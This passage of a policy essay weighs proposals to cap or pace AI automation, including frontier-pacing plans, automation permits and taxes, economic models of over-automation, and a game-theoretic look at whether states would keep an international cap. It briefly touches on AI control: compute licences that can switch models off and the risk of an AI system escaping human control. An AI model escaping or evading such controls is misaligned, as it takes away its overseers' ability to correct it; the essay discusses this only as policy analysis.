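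In an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave some idea of how he would enforce limits. He called for widely mandated safety requirements, upheld by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. For now the companies have only the White House Accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29. Trump described it as "morally binding" (Mint, *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*), which means no court can enforce it.

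These limits would protect people's ability to monitor AI. Pachocki also wants people to remain part of the process by which AI improves, but a perplexity score doesn't show who makes decisions. A company could use a very capable model only as an adviser, or let a weak one make the final decision on a million loans.

### The pace proposals of 2026

Other proposals concern the pace of AI development. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and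 they propose no numerical limit.

The reason for an international effort is the one Patel gave for companies. The signers say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. OpenAI has since promised in its policy plan to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

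Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The last step mainly concerns China, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he wants any agreement to deal with the risk of secret violations. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

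On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two parts that work as limits. The first is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. The second would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The agency would set those levels, and Amodei has not suggested any. He prefers this approach to a compute cap.

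The waiting period directly protects human decisions about AI development. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its successor with no human involvement, which he distinguishes from using AI to help with research. However, the new model could be used outside AI development immediately, so a welfare agency could use it to refuse claims while Anthropic's researchers were still waiting to use it in their experiments.

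Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add at most 84 days in total, or 540 days under the longest period Amodei proposes for the law. That is enough for some extra testing, but not for a legislature to react or for workers to retrain.

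Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill would not cap automation either, since ordinary AI could still take over one job after another. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Some people nevertheless hope these proposals will help workers. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) welcomes Pachocki's limits and calls for a global agreement on them, partly so that people can retrain and AI remains "a tool that people direct". Slower AI progress might well help people retrain. But none of these limits is defined in terms of jobs or who makes decisions, so a country could comply with all of them while its people lost their jobs and their control over decisions.

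### Illich and the idea of an overall limit

The idea that a society can have too much of a useful technology predates these drafts. Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, set it out in *Tools for Conviviality* in 1973. By "tools" he meant institutions such as schools and hospitals as well as machines. He argued that a tool first helps people and then, past a certain point, begins to defeat its own purpose. His main example was medicine. He thought that patients first had a better than even chance of effective treatment from a trained doctor around 1913, and that by the mid-1950s medicine was creating illness and dependence.

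Illich also described a "radical monopoly." When a city rebuilds around cars, people who would rather walk can no longer get to work, so they lose an option they had before anyone owned a car. People who would rather deal with a person could lose that option in the same way if banks closed their branches and every employer used software to screen applicants. This argument supports an overall limit better than it supports reserving particular decisions for humans, because no single driver or bank takes the option away.

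Illich wanted citizens to set limits through politics, but he gave no percentage for automation. *Energy and Equity*, an essay from the same period, came closest to giving a number when it suggested that traffic faster than about 15 miles an hour makes a society less equal. Illich also did not judge a tool by whether a machine did the work. He praised the telephone because people could say what they liked to whomever they chose, even though automatic exchanges had by then replaced most operators. Someone who followed him would limit only the automation that makes people dependent.

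Post-growth writers, who argue that rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth, have developed his idea further. Andrea Vetter published a "matrix of convivial technology" in 2018 that judges a tool by qualities such as how easy it is to use, adapt and repair. The economist Tim Jackson favours care, crafts and culture, where much of the value comes from the time people spend, over constant gains in output per worker. But the numerical caps that post-growth writers propose usually apply to energy, materials or emissions. Such a cap could slow the construction of data centres and so act as an input cap, though it would have a different purpose.

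### Permits and minimum shares of human work

A numerical cap on automation could use tradable permits, as some environmental policies do. In the 1970s the economist Herman Daly proposed that governments auction a fixed number of rights to extract natural resources, and several governments now do something similar with carbon emissions. An automation permit would allow a firm to automate a certain amount of work, and firms could trade permits. The legislature would set the total, and an agency would audit the firms. Unlike an automation tax, this system would fix the amount of automation and let the price of permits vary.

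If permits could be traded, they would go to the firms that save most by automating, and these may not be the firms where people mind automation least. Suppose a permit lets a firm automate one full-time job for a year. If a warehouse saves €20,000 by automating a job and a private prison saves €60,000, the prison will outbid the warehouse. The country stays under its cap, but the prison replaces guards before the warehouse replaces packers. A government that used permits would still need a separate list of decisions reserved for humans.

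International trade in permits could defeat the purpose of the cap, which is to keep governments dependent on their own citizens' work. If two countries of equal size may each automate half of their work, and one sells all its permits to the other, average automation stays at 50%, but the buyer can automate everything. Its government would then no longer need its citizens' work. Carbon permits can cross borders because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. But people's leverage over their government depends on how much work is automated in their own country, so each country would need a separate cap.

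A limit on automation can set a minimum share of human labour instead of a quota on machines. Long Beach's rules on self-checkouts and Oregon's on petrol pumps take this form. Unions have also won such rules by bargaining. Broadway's musicians struck in 2003 to keep a minimum number of players in each theatre, after producers had prepared to replace them with computerised "virtual orchestras". The settlement kept the minimums but cut the number for the largest theatres from at least 24 players to 18 or 19.

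A minimum number of musicians on Broadway is easier to enforce than a minimum for human work across an economy, because anyone can count the musicians in an orchestra pit and a Broadway show cannot move to a country without the rule. A national minimum would have to rely on one of the disputed measures of automation, and businesses could move to countries without it. An international minimum would also require countries with very different economies to agree on a number. A country of small farms might be 20% automated and a country of chip factories 70%, so a 60% ceiling on automation would not constrain the first and would require the second to dismantle machines.

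### The proposals compared

The permit scheme in the last row is hypothetical.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who sets the level | Who enforces it | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman's rule | Companies with no human in charge | The rule itself: at least one person | States or model providers | Human authority in companies, if the person really decides |
| Ban on AI ownership | AI's right to own and trade | Legislatures, all or nothing | Courts, banks and registries | Human ownership |
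| Miotti | Models above 10²⁴ FLOP, including their use | The treaty, then an agency | States, with an agency to verify | Safety from dangerous AI |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's council | Inspectors, sanctions and, at worst, force | Human survival |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP in total, 10²⁰ per second | Governments, by agreement | Governments and chip makers | Human control of AI |
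| Pachocki's limits | Perplexity and other measures | AI developers together | Undecided | The ability to monitor AI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided | The option to slow down |
| Amodei | Time between models, and capability without matching safety | A qualified agency | Regulators | Time for safety work, and human involvement in building AI |
| Automation permits | All automated work | A legislature or treaty body | Auditors | People's share of work |

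### Whether an input cap can stand in for an overall cap

Since computing power is much easier to count than automation, a government might hope that capping the first would be enough to limit the second. The difficulty is that the amount of automation depends on two things:

*automated share* = *share of work machines can do* × *share of that work handed to them*

A ban on better models would not stop firms from automating more work with existing ones. Suppose machines can do 40% of a country's work and firms have handed over a quarter of that, so the country is 10% automated. Under the ban, automation could still rise to 40%. If the country wanted to stay below 30%, it would reach that limit once firms had handed over three-quarters of what machines could do. In a 2024 interview with Patel, when models were much weaker, Schulman said that their use would still grow a lot even if they never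 improved again.

The first figure would also change somewhat. MIRI's draft allows further training of existing models up to 10²³ FLOP, which may be enough to adapt one to a particular job. Its research ban doesn't cover methods such as better prompts, which improve a model's work without changing the model. Chip factories could also keep producing under supervision, so more machines would be available each year to run the permitted models.

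An input cap is more useful against automation that does not exist yet. Even the best models failed Epoch AI's tests of its employees' work, so they probably cannot yet run a whole company by themselves. Freezing models near their present level might delay the production web for many years, without anyone having to count decisions. An input cap may therefore work better here than Schulman's rule, which a company can satisfy with one signature. But it is uncertain how far present models are from running a company, since the best ones already finish tasks that take a person a week, and someone may learn to combine them into a working company.

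To reduce automation, a treaty would have to limit the use of models as well as their training. Miotti's proposed treaty does this, but only by removing every large model from every task, including tasks that most people would gladly leave to AI. Metering computation is more flexible. Aguirre describes chips that run only while someone keeps renewing a licence for a set amount of computation, and presents this as a way to switch a model off. A government could use the same licences to limit the total amount of AI work in the country.

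A ration on computation would be the closest practical substitute for an overall cap, but it would need constant adjustment. If the amount of work models could do with the same computation doubled every year, a fixed ration would allow 32 times as much automation after five years. It would also miss simple programs that need hardly any computation, including some that can refuse housing benefit.

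## What a cap would cost, and whether markets automate too much

A cap makes a difference only where it keeps people doing work that machines would otherwise do, and someone has to bear the cost of the slower or more expensive result. That cost could be enormous if a few human tasks delay everything else. However, in some economists' models, competing firms automate more than is good even for their own profits, so a little restraint would leave everyone better off.

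### How much a small human share slows the rest

Amdahl's law, which Patel applied to companies in his interview with Schulman, also helps to put a figure on the cost of a cap. If people keep a share *h* of a process and machines do the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Suppose a housing claim takes a caseworker 100 minutes and machines work ten times as fast. Full automation cuts the time to 10 minutes. If the caseworker still does five minutes of the work, the machines do the other 95 minutes' worth in 9.5, and the claim takes 14.5 minutes, about 6.9 times as fast as without machines. If the caseworker does 20 minutes of the work, the claim takes 28 minutes and the speed-up is only about 3.6 times. The table gives the speed-up for other combinations.

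| Share kept by people | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Limit, however fast the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A fixed human share therefore slows work more, relative to full automation, as machines get faster. When machines are ten times as fast as people, an agency that leaves 20% of the work to people takes 2.8 times as long as a fully automated one. When machines are 100 times as fast, it takes about 21 times as long.

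The formula leaves out something that softens this result. It describes how long one claim takes, but staff who no longer do the other steps can move to the steps that people keep, so the agency can settle many more claims. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes account of such moves in a model of AI research. With unlimited computing power, the most research that *L* human researchers and their AI systems can do is

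*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *α* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *σ* measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do 95% of the tasks and *σ* is 0.5, research output can reach at most 400 times what the same researchers could produce without AI. So a rule that kept 5% of AI research tasks for people would still allow a very large acceleration, but growth would slow as output neared that limit.

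*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project as many small decisions, some so unfamiliar to the AI that a person has to make them. The human share therefore comes from the work itself, not from a legal requirement. If 5% of decisions are unfamiliar, a project with 1,000 decisions needs a person for 50 of them, and one with 10,000 needs a person for 500. Better AI lowers the percentage, but human effort still grows in proportion to the project. Once no decisions are unfamiliar, human effort drops straight to a fixed amount, whatever the project's size. If the model is right, a legal minimum of even 1% is very different from no minimum, because it would keep human effort growing with the project.

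Amdahl's law also treats the human minutes as pure delay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking by people is valuable work, and that it becomes the last bottleneck even when AI carries out 99% of everything else. Firms that skip it can fill the economy with output that looks useful but isn't. Sensible firms would then keep some of the human share of the work even if the law didn't require it. But the experiments on human approval raise doubts about how much of this checking would catch anything, and a firm may skip it if the harm falls on someone else.

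### What a freeze would have cost

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of essential tasks, so the slowest, which they call "weak links", limit total output. When *σ* is 0.5, their formula for output reduces to Amdahl's law. They think 0.3 fits the evidence better, and at that value the slowest tasks limit output even more.

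One calculation suggests that a cap would sacrifice surprisingly little output. Suppose machines took over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of US output, and became infinitely productive at it. Output would rise by only 18% if *σ* is 0.3, and by 50% if it is 0.5. A law that reserved all cognitive work for people would give up no more than that, leaving aside the discoveries that automated researchers might make.

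Their historical estimate is much less comforting. It supposes that US businesses automated only the tasks that machines already did in 1950, about a third of the total, while those machines kept improving. This is close to an overall cap, and it would have eliminated at least 87% of the growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023. Productivity rose about 2.4-fold in those 73 years, but under the cap it would have risen by roughly 12%.

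The exact figure depends on uncertain assumptions and data. If *σ* is 0.1, the loss falls to 57%. Jones and Tonetti also relied on ChatGPT to list the essential tasks and to judge how much of each one machines had taken over in each decade. If ChatGPT made automation look twice as fast as it was, their method no longer establishes much of a loss. They also assume that inventors would have made the same progress under the cap, although some would surely have turned to tools that help people with the tasks they still did. Still, it is hard to believe that an economy with the telephone operators, typists and farmhands of 1950 would be nearly as rich as today's.

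By the same count, machines did 81% of the tasks in US private business by 2023. If lawmakers counted this way, a cap of 80% would require some firms to hand work back to people.

Jones and Tonetti compare a future economy that eventually automates everything with one in which people always keep 3% of the tasks. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, the two are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, but the comparison shows how much the cost of permanently reserving a few tasks for people depends on the speed of AI. Nobody alive today would notice that cost if AI advances slowly, but it could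 exceed everything the economy now produces if AI advances quickly.

These estimates are preliminary and disputed. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest case Jones considers, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to the weight economists give to bottlenecks. Lawmakers could also choose the 3% badly. In the model, people keep the tasks machines do worst, but a list of decisions chosen on moral grounds may include some that machines do very well.

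Bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will not come until machines take over the vast majority of weak links, while someone can do great damage by breaking just one. A criminal could use a model that writes superb software to attack the financial system while people still do most of the economy's work. An overall cap on automation would postpone the gains but do little to prevent such an attack.

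### Cures and cheaper goods

The people most opposed to delay say it would mean lost lives as well as lost money. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, say that automating all jobs would bring vast material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of people's lives, and might even end chronic pain. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and they consider full automation inevitable as well as good.

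They use the example of cleaning a room to explain why assistance is not enough. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. The same would be true of laboratories. If people must take part in every experiment, the number of experiments depends on the number of trained people.

Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how much sooner the cures would come, so they haven't established their claim that the benefits far exceed the costs. They also have a business that depends on it. But even a short delay could be terrible. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If a treatment would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a cap that delayed it by a year would lead to about a million more deaths.

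This objection is strong against a cap that covers medical research, but weak against a rule that keeps criminal sentencing for judges, since automating sentencing would not help patients live longer. A government could exempt research, much as the MIRI draft would allow larger training runs for medical technology. The exemption would have to be broad, though, because a drug also needs trials, manufacturing and regulatory review, and a cap that covered those steps would still delay new treatments.

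### When an occupation writes the rule

A rule that keeps humans making decisions for the public's benefit also protects those people's jobs. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman complained about New York's subway conductors and imagined every occupation pressing the government to keep AI out of its work. The public would then lose many of the benefits of AI for reasons unrelated to human control.

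This pressure often succeeds because a few people gain a lot from the rule and many people each lose a little. Suppose a rule keeps 1,000 people in jobs that pay €50,000 a year, and ten million residents cover the cost through fares and taxes. Each worker has €50,000 a year at stake and each resident has €5, so the workers will come to every hearing while hardly any residents will write to object.

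Some existing laws that reserve decisions for people have this mixture of motives. California's medical association, for example, sponsored the state's law on denials of medical care. That doesn't make the law bad, because a patient whose insurer refuses to cover an operation has good reason to want someone with medical training to look at the case. But because the motives are mixed, a legislature should ask for evidence from patients as well as the profession.

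It also helps if the rule specifies the decision rather than the job. A law could require a trained person to settle disputed benefit refusals without specifying their profession, and it could expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. Neither precaution works well for an overall cap. Someone has to decide which tasks count towards the total and which sectors are exempt, and each choice is worth money to an industry or a union.

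### Why competing firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) disputes the assumption made so far that firms automate when it makes the economy richer. A firm that replaces a worker saves the worker's pay, but the worker then has less to spend, and much of that spending would have gone to the firm's competitors. The firm therefore keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

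Their model has *N* identical firms in one industry. Each chooses what share of its tasks to automate and saves an amount *s* on every task it hands to a machine. Every automated task also reduces the industry's sales by *ℓ*, and the firms share this loss equally. Fitting the machines into the business gets harder as the firm automates more, at a rate *k*. (In this model *k* is a cost, and has nothing to do with the speed of machines in Amdahl's law.)

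To see how it works, let a task cost 1 in wages and 0.4 with AI, so that *s* is 0.6. Dismissed workers recover 40% of their pay from new jobs or benefits and lose the other 0.6. They used to spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task takes *ℓ* = 0.3 out of its sales. With ten firms, the one that automates the task loses only 0.03. If *k* is 1, integration costs 0.3 for the next task when the firm has automated 30% of its tasks, and 0.5 when it has automated 50%. The firm goes on until this cost has used up what it gains:

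*each firm's choice* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* = (0.6 − 0.03)/1 = 57%

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

*best for all firms* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* = (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 30%

Knowing this doesn't help a firm. The table shows how its profit changes for each task it started with, compared with an industry where nobody automates.

| | The other nine automate 30% | The other nine automate 57% |
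|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 30% | +0.045 | −0.028 |
| This firm automates 57% | +0.081 | +0.009 |

Each firm earns more by automating 57%, whatever the others do. All ten therefore do so, and each ends up with about a fifth of the gain it could have had. Workers also lose, because their income, including what they recover, falls to 66% of the original wage bill, compared with 82% at 30% automation.

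Competition makes this worse. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and stop automating at 30%, while two firms would stop at 45%. Better AI can also widen the gap. If machines produce more than the workers they replace, each firm automates more in the hope of winning customers from its rivals, but because every firm does so, none gains any.

A voluntary agreement fails because each member profits from breaking it. Even if five of the ten firms kept to one, they would still automate 45%, because they would ignore the harm to the other five. Taxing profits doesn't change how much firms automate, since the most profitable choice before the tax is also the most profitable after it. An unconditional basic income doesn't change it either, because it gives firms the same extra sales however much they automate. Giving workers shares in their firms reduces the excess automation but doesn't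 eliminate it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend an automation tax equal to the harm that each firm does to the others:

*tax per automated task* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

A firm now pays 0.27 in tax and loses 0.03 in sales, so it faces the full 0.3 and chooses 30%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If that helped more workers find good jobs, *ℓ* and the tax would both shrink.

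The case for the tax disappears when machines become very easy to install. With *k* at 0.3 instead of 1, the firms would choose to automate everything even if they decided together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this and recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits for such an economy. Their model therefore supports restraint during a transition, but not a permanent ceiling.

They also admit that the evidence is thin. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 but cited AI for only about 55,000 of them. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, which they acknowledge would take far more displacement than has happened so far.

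### Workers who cannot borrow

Whatever their rivals do, firms may also automate too fast because the workers they replace have trouble borrowing. These workers typically earn less for some years before their earnings partly recover. They would like to borrow against their later earnings, but banks are reluctant to lend to someone without a job. Beraja and Zorzi (2023), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that this difficulty in borrowing is enough to make automation inefficient.

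Automation costs money now and pays off later. A shareholder with savings may gladly give up €100 today for €110 next year, but a dismissed clerk who is behind on the rent would rather have the €100 now. Firms invest according to shareholders' preferences, so they put too little weight on the years when displaced workers are short of money. A tax that slows automation leaves more to consume in those years.

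In a version of the model fitted to the US economy, the best policy is a tax that slows automation, so that half of it is complete after 22 years instead of 15. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.20%.

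These are modest gains, and the government could get them in other ways. The tax would be unnecessary if the government could give displaced workers enough money to get through the bad years. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving these workers the same benefit would take about $20,000 each, far more in total than the United States budgets for its existing programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Taxing automation may therefore be easier than compensating the workers it displaces. But a tax that ends after 25 years is a pace limit. The case for it, like the layoff trap, doesn't support permanently reserving a fixed share of work for people.

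### Where the lost spending goes

The layoff trap depends on money leaving the industry and not coming back. The firm's owners now have that money, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that rich owners save more of any extra income and spend the rest on luxuries that mass-market firms don't make. Even if owners spent half their profits on the industry's own products, the ten firms in the example would still automate about 55%.

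That defends the argument within one industry, but in deciding whether a whole country should automate less, a yacht builder's sales count as much as a supermarket's. Money that owners save can also return as spending, because more saving tends to lower interest rates until someone else borrows the money and spends it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that if rates can fall freely, automation shifts demand without destroying it, and no corrective tax is needed. They think their argument holds when rates are already close to zero, or when displaced workers can't borrow.

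Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, examine what governments could do about demand. In their example, automation raises the amount an economy can produce by 10% and the share of income going to capital from 40% to 43%. If the central bank leaves inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged, output ends up about 7% lower, because wages shrink and wage earners do most of the spending. If it sets rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10%. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict either outcome.

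Fornaro and Wolf do expect the central bank to have trouble. At first, full employment may require lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay outright, prices have to rise instead. Later, the bank may have to cut rates below zero, which it can't easily do. They therefore suggest that the government pay part of firms' wage bills or reduce taxes on labour. This supports workers' incomes and holds down prices while firms go on automating.

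A large enough subsidy would also slow automation. In the layoff trap, paying a firm 0.27 for each task it leaves with a person has the same effect on its choice as charging it 0.27 for each task it automates, but the subsidy costs the government money while the tax raises revenue.

Automation may also create new work. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the usual examples in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026). Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service, and spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis. If displaced workers in the ten-firm example moved into jobs that paid 20% more than their old ones, each automated task would add 0.1 to the industry's sales. In that case, the firms would automate 61% of tasks when 70% would be best for them all, and the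 government should subsidise automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this case but doubt that it is the usual one, because research on earlier layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because an occupation can grow while the people a machine replaced never recover. New jobs in financial analysis do little for a 58-year-old bookkeeper, for example. Over a few decades, new work is a good reason not to fear a permanent loss of demand, but it may not help at all over five years.

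### Gans against steering AI

Instead of limiting automation, governments could try to steer inventors towards AI that makes workers more valuable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) propose nine kinds of policy for this in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, including tax reform and investment in AI for health care and education. They argue that firms and developers have poor incentives to build such tools, that early choices lock in later ones, and that the industry has an ideological preference for automation.

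In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans criticizes the proposal's basic definition, which counts a technology as pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, and a tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work expands what nurses can do but makes the doctor's expertise less scarce. Of the proposal's five types of technology, only the type that creates new tasks is clearly good for workers by this definition. Gans objects that, by the same standard, teaching everyone to read would have had mixed effects, because it ended the advantage of the few who already could.

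The objection also matters for limits on automation, because a law that restricted automation and encouraged augmentation would favour the nurse's tool, and doctors might campaign against that tool as fiercely as against a robot. The proposal includes loosening the licences that keep outsiders out of some occupations, and Gans remarks that doctors would hardly call that pro-worker. Reserving decisions for humans often does the opposite, since it gives licensed people work that nobody else may do.

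Gans would start with what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution, and he finds no clear answer in the proposal. That is a little unfair to Acemoglu and colleagues, who do name market failures, but it is hard to turn an ideology or a locked-in path into a tax rate. The arguments about the layoff trap and workers who can't borrow are better on this point, because each identifies a specific cost that firms ignore and yields a number that later evidence could show to be wrong.

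### Income without authority

In both models, a task matters because it pays a wage. Neither includes people judging, governing or refusing anything. If a government replaced every lost wage in full, *ℓ* and the best tax would both be zero, even if machines settled every court case and benefit claim. If displaced workers could borrow freely, Beraja and Zorzi's reason for slowing automation would also disappear.

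People can also keep their jobs without deciding anything. If caseworkers only type answers into software that decides the claims, their wages still support demand, and the agency owes no automation tax on the typing. These models can justify slowing automation to protect incomes or demand, but they do not show that humans should decide. The case for having a person sentence defendants needs an argument such as role-reversibility, which would apply equally in a country with no unemployment.

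### A tax or a cap

If automation goes too far, a government can raise its price or limit its quantity. With perfect information, the choice makes little difference. In the example, a tax of 0.27 leads the firms to automate 30% of their tasks. A cap of 30% with tradable permits has the same result, and the permits sell for 0.27. If the government auctions the permits, it collects the same revenue as it would from the tax.

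The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between a tax and a cap matters when the government is unsure how much firms gain from the activity, since only a cap then guarantees the quantity. A cap does better than a tax if each additional unit does much more harm than the last, but worse if it does about the same harm.

In the layoff trap, each automated task does the same harm. Suppose the government expects firms to save 0.6 per task, but the true figure is either 0.8 or 0.4. The best level of automation is then 50% or 10%, respectively. Under the tax of 0.27, firms choose these levels because they know their own savings and the tax charges them for the rest of the cost. A cap of 30% allows too little automation in the first case and too much in the second. Either way, the firms lose 0.02 per task, nearly half of the 0.045 that the policy was meant to secure.

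The tax doesn't have to be exact, because the loss grows with the square of the error. A government that set it at 0.20 would get 37% automation instead of 30%, and would still avoid more than nine-tenths of the loss. But it would have to measure how much each firm automates, which is as hard for a tax as for a cap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records and audits of what firms buy could give a rough figure.

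The loss of human influence may follow a different pattern. In the earlier example of a general strike, people keep their power until 800 workplaces have automated, and lose it when one more does. A tax is dangerous here because if automation turns out to be more profitable than expected, firms will pay the tax and automate more than 800 workplaces. A cap of 800 holds however profitable automation becomes.

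But this advantage depends on knowing where the line is, and nobody does. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 90%, each additional percentage point of automation within that range carries the same 2% chance of crossing it. The expected harm then rises steadily, as in the layoff trap, and on Weitzman's reasoning a tax is again the better choice. But to set that tax, the government would have to put a price on a 2% chance of losing self-government for good. If it can't, it might combine the two, with a tax for the harm to incomes and a ceiling well below the levels where the line most likely lies. No model supplies a number for that ceiling, so the government would have to choose it out of caution.

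Neither instrument works well in one country alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a national automation tax could push firms to automate abroad instead, and they suggest either international coordination or a border charge like those on carbon-intensive imports. For example, a country could tax imported insurance or software according to how much automated work went into it. This would be harder to enforce than a charge on steel, which customs officers can weigh, because they would have to rely on a foreign insurer's own report of how many insurance claims a person had handled.

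## Whether states would keep to a cap

A border charge can discourage firms from moving abroad, but an international cap also requires governments to promise to limit automation and then keep that promise. Some governments could gain a lot by breaking it.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, have agreed to cap automation, and each now chooses whether to keep to the cap or automate freely. The table gives each government's payoff in points, with A's first. The points cover everything that government cares about, including income, military strength and its people's influence.

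| | B keeps the cap | B automates freely |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A automates freely | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B keeps to the cap, state A gets 5 points by automating and 3 by keeping to it too. If B automates, A gets 1 point by automating and none by keeping to the cap. Whatever B does, A does better by automating, and the same is true of B. Both automate and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept to the cap. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios has described the race between AI companies in the same way.

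The numbers are assumptions. Barnett and colleagues, who think full automation would benefit almost everyone, would put more than 3 points in the bottom right corner, which would make the cap a mistake. The points are also for governments rather than their citizens, and a ruler who would like to need the public less may count the public's loss of influence as a gain. A limit that foreign competition hardly affects, such as a rule that judges must be human, creates no dilemma and needs no treaty.

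Countries deal with each other year after year, so A can threaten to automate as soon as it catches B cheating. Suppose that B cheats for *n* years before A notices, and that both then automate for good. B gets 5 points a year at first and 1 point a year afterwards, instead of 3 throughout. If B's government values each year's points at *d* times those of the year before, keeping the cap pays as long as

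*d*ⁿ ≥ 1/2

With *d* at 0.9, the threat works if A discovers the cheating within six years. With *d* at 0.7, as it would be for a government that looks little further than the next election, A has to discover it within one year. The threat fails if a head start lasts. If B could still get 4 points every year even after A responded, B would gain by cheating however soon A noticed.

Penalties can also change the choice. If B has an even chance of getting caught and the penalty is worth 4 points, the expected penalty is 2 points, which equals what B gains by cheating while A keeps the cap. With a larger penalty or a higher chance of detection, B would do better to keep the cap too.

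Fear of a shared disaster can make each country willing to keep the cap if it trusts the other to do so. Suppose that if either country automates freely, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs both of them 10 points. Every outcome except mutual restraint is then worth an average of 3 points less to each country. A gets 3 points if both keep the cap and only 2 if it automates alone, so it no longer gains by cheating when B keeps the cap. But if B automates, A still does better by automating too (−2 points instead of −3).

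Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, relies on this change when he says in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". In the example, the cap holds only if both governments put the chance of catastrophe above 20%, and a government that puts it at 5% will still want to cheat. The argument also applies better to an AI system escaping human control, which could harm every country, than to a gradual loss of human influence, which mainly harms the people of the country that automates and may suit its rulers.

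### A story in which the agreements fail

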